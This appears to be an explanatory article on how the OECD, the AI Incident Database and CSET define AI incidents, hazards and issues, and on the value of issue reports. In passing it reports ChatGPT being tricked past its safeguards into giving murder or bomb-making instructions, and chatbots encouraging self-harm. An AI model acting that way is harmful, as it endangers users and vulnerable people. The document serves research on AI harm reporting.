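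They tested both collections on cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. A search of US entries in the OECD's monitor found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AIID had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases, three were general accounts and three were reports of safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers. The AIID lists the safety tests as incidents, but they look more like hazards in the OECD's sense, and under the AIID's current guide they would probably be issues or fall outside its scope.

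The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published in early 2026, compares proportions of coverage, which is safer than comparing totals across databases. It sorts the monitor's media reports into 14 themes and tracks whether attention to each is increasing, intermittent or declining. However, this method measures media coverage, not how often harm occurs.

### Harm that nobody can observe

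All three schemes depend on someone being able to tell whether harm has happened. This is easy for a broken arm but much harder for what Hoffmann and Frase call "intangible" harm, which nobody can directly observe. In their example, a child sees a violent, age-inappropriate video on YouTube. A bystander could see the video and the child's tears, but not the harm itself. The child might also suffer harm without crying, or with nobody else in the room.

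This is a harm event if the video harmed the child, and a harm issue if it only could have. After reviewing many AIID incidents, Hoffmann and Frase decided not to make this distinction for intangible harm in their taxonomy for the database. They found it inherently less clear for such harm, and the reports often lacked the detail needed to make it. CSET's near-miss category therefore applies only to tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss and physical damage.

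People can also disagree about whether something is a harm. In October 2020, a Scottish football club's AI camera repeatedly mistook a referee's bald head for the ball and failed to broadcast the action. Hoffmann and Frase note that some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might say it distressed the fans or the referee.

The voice-cloning case has the same difficulty. A mother who hears what sounds like her daughter begging for ransom money may be badly shaken even if the bank protects her savings. The OECD counts psychological harm as harm to health, so her distress would make the scam an incident rather than a hazard.

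These cases are easier for the AIID's editors. Because the AIID counts both harm and near harm as incidents, they don't have to decide whether the mother or the child really suffered. They still have to decide whether the alleged harm was more than a nuisance, so the case of the referee's bald head would be hard for them too. The drawback is that the AIID's incident count combines events that harmed people with events that nearly did.

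### Attempts at a common vocabulary

The three schemes differ even though their authors worked together. Perset and Aranda thank Kevin Paeth for initial research and drafting, and Sean McGregor and CSET's Heather Frase for feedback. The Digital Safety Research Institute, where Paeth and McGregor worked, says they drew on their experience developing the AIID. McGregor welcomed the result as a "consensus definition".

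The OECD and the AIID probably disagree over near misses because they had different starting points. The OECD's definitions followed a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, which commonly used "hazard" for potential harm and "incident" for actual harm. A near miss causes no actual harm, so the OECD classed it as a hazard. The AIID began as a collection of events, a category that includes near misses.

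In September 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that issues are often "incidents waiting to happen" and compared them to the OECD's hazards. They expected "hazard" to become the dominant term because it is more common in product safety, and said they would harmonise the AIID's issues with it.

The AIID has since moved towards the OECD's vocabulary but hasn't adopted its category boundaries. Its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), which sets conditions for adding new classification schemes, refers to "incidents or hazards" and doesn't mention issues. It also gives preference to schemes that users can map to other major taxonomies. But the October 2026 guide keeps "AI issue" as the official term, which Atherton and McGregor explain as a "hazard, vulnerability, recurring concern, or potential harm" that is not yet tied to a qualifying event. The AIID still classifies near harms as incidents.

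Renaming issues "hazards" without redefining them would make the confusion worse, because "hazard" would include near misses in the OECD's database and exclude them in the AIID. The words "or be detected" in the AIID's definition also make unnoticed harm an issue, whereas the OECD's definition makes it an incident because the harm has already happened. To match the OECD, the AIID would have to stop classifying near harms as incidents and reclassify some of its issues as incidents.

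A smaller change would make the data convertible. The AIID could mark which of its incidents are near harms, and the OECD could add a near-miss option to its reporting framework. Researchers could then group near misses under either definition, without either organisation changing its own.

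## What have issue reports been used for, and how useful are they?

There is very little public evidence that anyone has used issue reports for anything beyond searching. The main statistics drawn from the AIID are counts of incidents. No one appears to have published how many issue reports the database holds, what share of the archive they make up, or how many of their warnings came true.

The case for issue reports therefore rests mostly on a few examples and on experience in other industries. The reports could still be useful, because a product manager who found a warning in the database and changed a design would have no particular reason to tell anyone.

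### A searchable collection without a published count

In December 2022, McGregor and colleagues announced that people could search issue reports. They called the list "growing" but didn't give its size. They also provided machine translations into Spanish and French. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page now offers charts of incidents over time, of the delay before each incident's first report, and of the publications that supply reports, but it has no view devoted to issue reports. A page of "flagged incidents" lists reports that "may have issues", which here means problems with the record, not AI issues.

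Researchers could probably count the AIID's issue reports easily, since editors mark each report as an incident or an issue and the whole database is available to download. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) gives a comparable count for the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies. In September 2024, AIAAIC had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, so issues were 29% of the total. For the AIID, the paper gives 759 incidents and more than 3,500 reports, with no separate number for issues. AIAAIC may use the word "issue" differently, so its 29% isn't a good estimate for the AIID.

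The clearest examples of issue reports are still the three headlines in the 2022 announcement, about the Chinese AI prosecutor, deepfakes in online relationships, and altered street signs. The editors don't seem to have published a follow-up on any of them. The deepfake warning has broadly come true, since the AIID now lists many incidents in which scammers used deepfakes. This is weak evidence that the report was useful, because the warning was so broad that some later event was almost certain to match it.

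The Palestinian checkpoint reports come closest to a documented move from issue to incident. But the editors filed at least some of this material as an incident because they took a broader view of harm, so the move doesn't show that an issue report predicted harm.

Early warnings can also be recorded as incidents. In *ChatGPT Incidents and Issues*, Lam (2023) compiled the incidents that reached the database soon after ChatGPT's release. Despite the title, Lam left out issues, noting that readers could search for them separately. In one incident, users tricked ChatGPT into giving instructions for murder or bomb-making, although nobody knew whether anyone had followed them. Lam pointed to the damage to OpenAI's reputation. Under the 2026 guide, editors might well classify this as an issue, so a search for early warnings about chatbots needs to cover both categories.

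### What users of the database count

Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on trends in AI, uses the AIID to track the number of incidents each year. Globaia, which keeps its own timeline of AI failures, cites the 2026 edition's count of 362 incidents in 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Atherton, one of the database's editors, also counts incidents over time, and reported 109 new incident IDs for February to April 2026 and 148 for May to July in successive roundups.

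Leaving issue reports out of these totals is reasonable because editors don't group reports about the same weakness, so totals that included them would partly reflect publicity. But without issue reports, a year would look fairly calm even if researchers had discovered many new attacks that criminals had not yet used.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to read the reports attached to each AIID incident, classify the incident's cause and type of risk, and score its severity across ten kinds of harm. The 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have used the results, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). The tracker scores incidents rather than individual reports, so a report filed only as an issue gets no score.

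This omission matters more for the tracker than for the AI Index. Discrimination and toxicity is one of the three most common risk domains in the AIID, and some of the best evidence of discrimination is statistical. Because Atherton and McGregor now class much of this evidence as issues, the tracker could miss discrimination that has already happened as well as warnings of future harm.

The editors' own work on applying the data also centers on incidents. In *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, an August 2026 post on the AI Incident Database's blog, Anastassia Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton discuss using past incidents to prevent recurrence. An issue report would instead be used to prevent the first occurrence.

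### A warning before the harm

The history of ChatGPT and mental health suggests what an issue report could have achieved. In March 2025, OpenAI and researchers at MIT published a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused them, since unhappy people may use it more. Under the AIID's current guide, such a study would probably count as an issue.

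The next month, Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) later identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

An issue report in March would probably have made little difference to OpenAI, which already had the findings. Its safety researchers had suggested nudging people to take breaks during very long sessions, but the company didn't adopt the idea until months later. The report might have been more useful to parents, schools and other developers, who knew less.

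Some warnings were also made privately, so the database could not have included them. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the newspaper that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Employees debated the problem in memos and on Slack, rather than in the public documents that the database archives.

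### Practical objections

The first problem is that press coverage is a poor guide to which risks matter. The MIT AI Risk Repository warns that the AIID's data inevitably has some sampling bias because reporting is voluntary. That warning is about incidents, but the bias is probably worse for issues. A car crash leaves an injured person and a police report even if no national newspaper covers it, while a danger with no victims becomes public only if someone finds it interesting enough to write about. This makes altered stop signs more likely to be reported than badly calibrated credit models.

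Coverage also depends on who searches for incidents. The AI Incident Database credits Atherton with 3,336 report contributions, roughly half of the collection. One advantage is that an editor who notices a gap can try to fill it. In early 2026, Atherton ran concentrated searches of Balkan and Southeastern European news and fact-checking services for incidents the database had missed. Editors could search technical papers for missed issues in the same way, but they would need a rule for choosing among thousands of papers.

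Another objection is that issue reports don't rate severity or likelihood. Agarwal and Nene compared the data fields of the AIID and AIAAIC and criticized both for failing to record how severe an incident was or what caused it. They proposed a schema of 30 fields, including severity, cause and software version, along with a taxonomy for infrastructure such as telecoms and power grids. Their criticism concerns incidents, but the gap is more serious for issues, because no harm has occurred yet from which readers could judge severity. The proposed schema wouldn't fully solve this, because it asks for the date of the incident and has no field for likelihood, which past events don't need.

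Other organisations could add ratings without any change to the database, as MIT does for incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository tested this approach by asking two experts to classify ten incidents independently and then agree on answers. It compared the agreed answers with those of eight language models. It measured agreement on severity with a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. The two experts scored only 0.31 before they discussed their answers. After the researchers refined the instructions, the best model agreed with the final answers at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other.

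Ten incidents is a very small sample, and the researchers refined the instructions on the same ten. Still, if experts agree only modestly about the severity of harms that have happened, rating harms that haven't happened will presumably be harder. A simpler label might be more reliable, such as whether anyone already uses the system in a setting where failure would matter.

A third objection, suggested by the database's design, is that readers can't tell whether an issue has been fixed or has come true. A report's page shows the source text, a link to the original and any associated incidents, but not the issue's status. Someone who finds an old article about fooling image classifiers with stickers has to work out separately whether current cars are vulnerable.

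Labeling an issue "fixed" could mislead people. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, points out that engineers can patch security flaws, whereas AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to correct in the model itself. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a thousand may improve to one in a million without ever being fully fixed. This problem doesn't apply to warnings that have come true, which editors could link to the resulting incidents.

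Finally, a permissive category can fill with speculation, and McGregor and colleagues deliberately made issues "a more permissively defined category" than incidents. Wei and Heim, writing about reporting systems in general, warn that issue reports can overwhelm a system, especially if most are product complaints. The AIID's editors review submissions before accepting them, and keeping issues separate protects the incident statistics even if some weak reports get through. There is no public sign that speculation dominates the category, but it's hard to be sure without a count or a sample of its contents.

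### Near-miss reporting in other industries

The best evidence for collecting reports before anyone gets hurt comes from outside AI. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and healthcare. They found near misses valuable partly because they are so common. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite research that found reducing near misses can reduce the number of harmful events.

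This evidence supports the AIID's issue category only indirectly, because the AIID, like Wei and Heim, counts near misses as incidents. Wei and Heim define an issue as a condition of a system that could lead to an incident once the system interacts with the outside world. A near miss shows how a real sequence of events began and what stopped it, which a paper about a theoretical attack can't do. Wei and Heim think issue reports may also be useful, and some reporting systems in nuclear power and civil aviation appear to accept them, but Wei and Heim give no comparable evidence of results.

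Their main success story is NASA's ASRS, which has received more than two million reports since the 1970s. It regularly sends out feedback on hazards and has revealed some that other sources missed. Wei and Heim attribute its success to several conditions:

- NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so people trust it with their reports.
- Staff remove identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone.
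- The regulator involved the industry early in the design.

Confidentiality matters in other fields too. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from use in court. But confidentiality alone doesn't ensure participation. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for railroads, modeled on ASRS. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

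AIID issue reports meet only some of these conditions. The AIID can't punish anyone, and it accepts anonymous submissions, with 934 reports credited to anonymous contributors. However, most submitters pass on already public information. An engineer who knows of an unpublished flaw would first have to publish it or persuade a journalist to do so. The AIID couldn't protect the engineer from an employer or a lawsuit.

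Industry support is also limited. Wei and Heim note that most of the AIID's top contributors come from civil society. They also say that near-miss systems need clear definitions and enough detail about the people and systems involved, but the AIID sets no threshold for an issue and news articles often lack technical detail.

The largest gap is the lack of follow-up. In a mature reporting system, a report leads to an investigation, then a change in practice, then checks on whether the change worked. The AIID has no power to investigate and seems to have no procedure for returning to an issue. Companies or regulators could do this work, but Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's approach would transfer easily, because AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share information about their models.

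### Reporting in the future

McGregor suggested another reason for this reluctance at a NIST workshop on AI incident management on 14 May 2026. Companies need to catalogue accidents, failures, malfunctions and hazards to make better products, but safety data is also relevant to product liability, which makes collecting it "politically challenging". Warnings may be especially awkward, because a company that recorded a danger before anyone got hurt would find it hard to argue in court that it didn't know about it.

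McGregor said security is commercially simpler because companies already collaborate on vulnerabilities. They might therefore share a method for hijacking a chatbot more readily than evidence that the chatbot recommends dangerous doses of medicine, even if the dangerous recommendations are the worse problem. McGregor also argued that governments have their own interest in collecting data on accidents, failures and malfunctions, because they use AI systems extensively.

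McGregor proposed measures for "nowcasting", or estimating current levels of harm from incomplete data, as the next stage of the database's work. This is possible but "super hard", according to the slides. One method separates how widely people use a technology from how often it causes harm. Self-driving cars, for example, are becoming more common but also safer per mile.

McGregor's slides list forecasting as a further possibility. They don't mention issue reports, but these could help forecasters by identifying harms that have no track record yet. Forecasters would first need to know which system each report concerned and how many people used it.
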